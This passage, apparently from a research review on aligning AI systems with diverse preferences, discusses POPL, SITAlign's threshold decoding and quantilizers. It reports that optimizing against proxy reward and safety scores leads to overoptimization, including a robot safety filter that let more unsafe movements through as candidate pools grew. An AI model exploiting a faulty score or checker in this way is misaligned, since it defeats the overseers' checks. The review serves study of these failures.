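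A separate distribution for each option also can't show whether the same people keep losing. Suppose each of two decisions gives half the group 10 and the other half 0. If the same half wins both times, the totals are 20 and 0, but if the halves take turns, everyone gets 10. Each decision has the same distribution in both cases. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues raise this objection, and POPL avoids it because each of its scoring functions covers all the decisions.

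They tested this advantage on simulated robot tasks with two artificial groups, one that valued speed and one that valued slow, safe movements. POPL tended to find better policies for each group than a method that repeatedly fitted a single policy to all the comparisons, and found fairer compromises. The experiment measured each group's results separately, but the groups' preferences were rules the researchers had written.

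### Thresholds on one score

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes SITAlign, a method closer to true satisficing. It maximizes one score while requiring other scores to reach set thresholds. In the main test, it maximizes helpfulness while requiring a minimum harmlessness score.

SITAlign builds a response one token, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it takes ten likely tokens and samples continuations to estimate how helpful and how harmless the finished response would be after each. It then picks token z with probability proportional to

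D(z) · exp( [ H(z) + λ · S(z) ] / β ),

where D is the original model, H is expected helpfulness and S is expected harmlessness. The multiplier λ is zero if the harmlessness threshold is already met, and otherwise just large enough to meet it. Finding the exact λ at every token would be slow, so SITAlign uses an approximation and can miss the threshold.

The formula is a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight that adjusts at each step. The main baseline in the experiments, multi-objective decoding, also combines scores with weights but sets no minimum for any of them. The experiments therefore compare two ways of setting weights, and both methods still favor higher helpfulness scores without limit.

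To choose a threshold, the researchers sorted responses by their harmlessness scores, which ran from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of those scoring above −12 to be harmless. It also judged the final results by comparing each method's responses with a baseline model's. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than the competing method's, and SITAlign met a target of 50% wins and ties for harmlessness. In a second test, with a threshold for humor instead, its advantage in helpfulness was about 10%.

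But the rival scored higher on harmlessness, so some of SITAlign's advantage may come from trading harmlessness for helpfulness, which the rival could also do with different weights. A better comparison would adjust the rival's weights until both methods were equally harmless. The experiments also don't test whether thresholds prevent overoptimization, which the paper leaves to future work. Since the thresholds apply to qualities of a response, a response could pass all of them and still be unacceptable to a particular group.

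One could replace harmlessness with the minority's utility. In the running example at p = 0.8, a chooser who maximizes average welfare while guaranteeing each minority member at least 4 would pick C. But SITAlign's thresholds apply to expected scores, so they would also allow the earlier lottery that picks A with probability 3/7 and B otherwise. That lottery raises average welfare from 7.2 to 7.43 but leaves the minority with 0 with probability 3/7.

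Khattar and colleagues provide the only evidence here on how a threshold performs as the number of candidates grows. They tested a filter that discards every movement with a predicted safety violation, then picks the remaining one with the best progress score. When object positions were noisy, the number of decisions in which the filter let through an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. With more candidates, the checker missed more unsafe movements, and some of these had the best progress scores.

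A threshold on a faulty score can therefore fail in the same way as the score itself. This filter also satisficed only in part, because it maximized progress among the movements that passed. Taking the first movement to pass, as Simon's house seller would, puts much less optimization pressure on the checker, but Khattar and colleagues didn't test that rule.

### The missing test on people who disagree

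None of the studies reviewed here tests a quantilizer, or a threshold for each person, on real people with conflicting preferences while pressure on the proxy increases. The table shows how each experiment differs from such a test.

| Experiment | What it tests | Measure of true value | Groups of people measured separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalaf and colleagues | Randomization | A second reward model | None |
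| Khattar and colleagues, soft selection | Randomization | Task and safety rules in a simulator | None |
| Khattar and colleagues, safety filter | A threshold, then maximization | Safety rules in a simulator | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Caution, with randomization | Correct answers | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Caution | Correct answers | None |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Caution, by quantile | Labels for harm, human choices for helpfulness | None |
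| Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues | Caution, by quantile, and separate policies | The same labels and choices, and written rules for robots | Two artificial groups, in the robot tasks |
| *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* | A threshold, then maximization | GPT-4's judgments | None |

The CoVal data on collective consent come from real people, but with only four responses to each question there is almost nothing to overoptimize.

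A direct test would be feasible. Researchers could fit a proxy to comparisons made by some members of each group, generate thousands of responses to each question, and have a maximizer, a quantilizer and a threshold rule choose from increasingly large pools of those responses. Other members of each group would then rate the chosen responses and say whether they are acceptable. They would only have to judge the few responses that at least one rule had picked.
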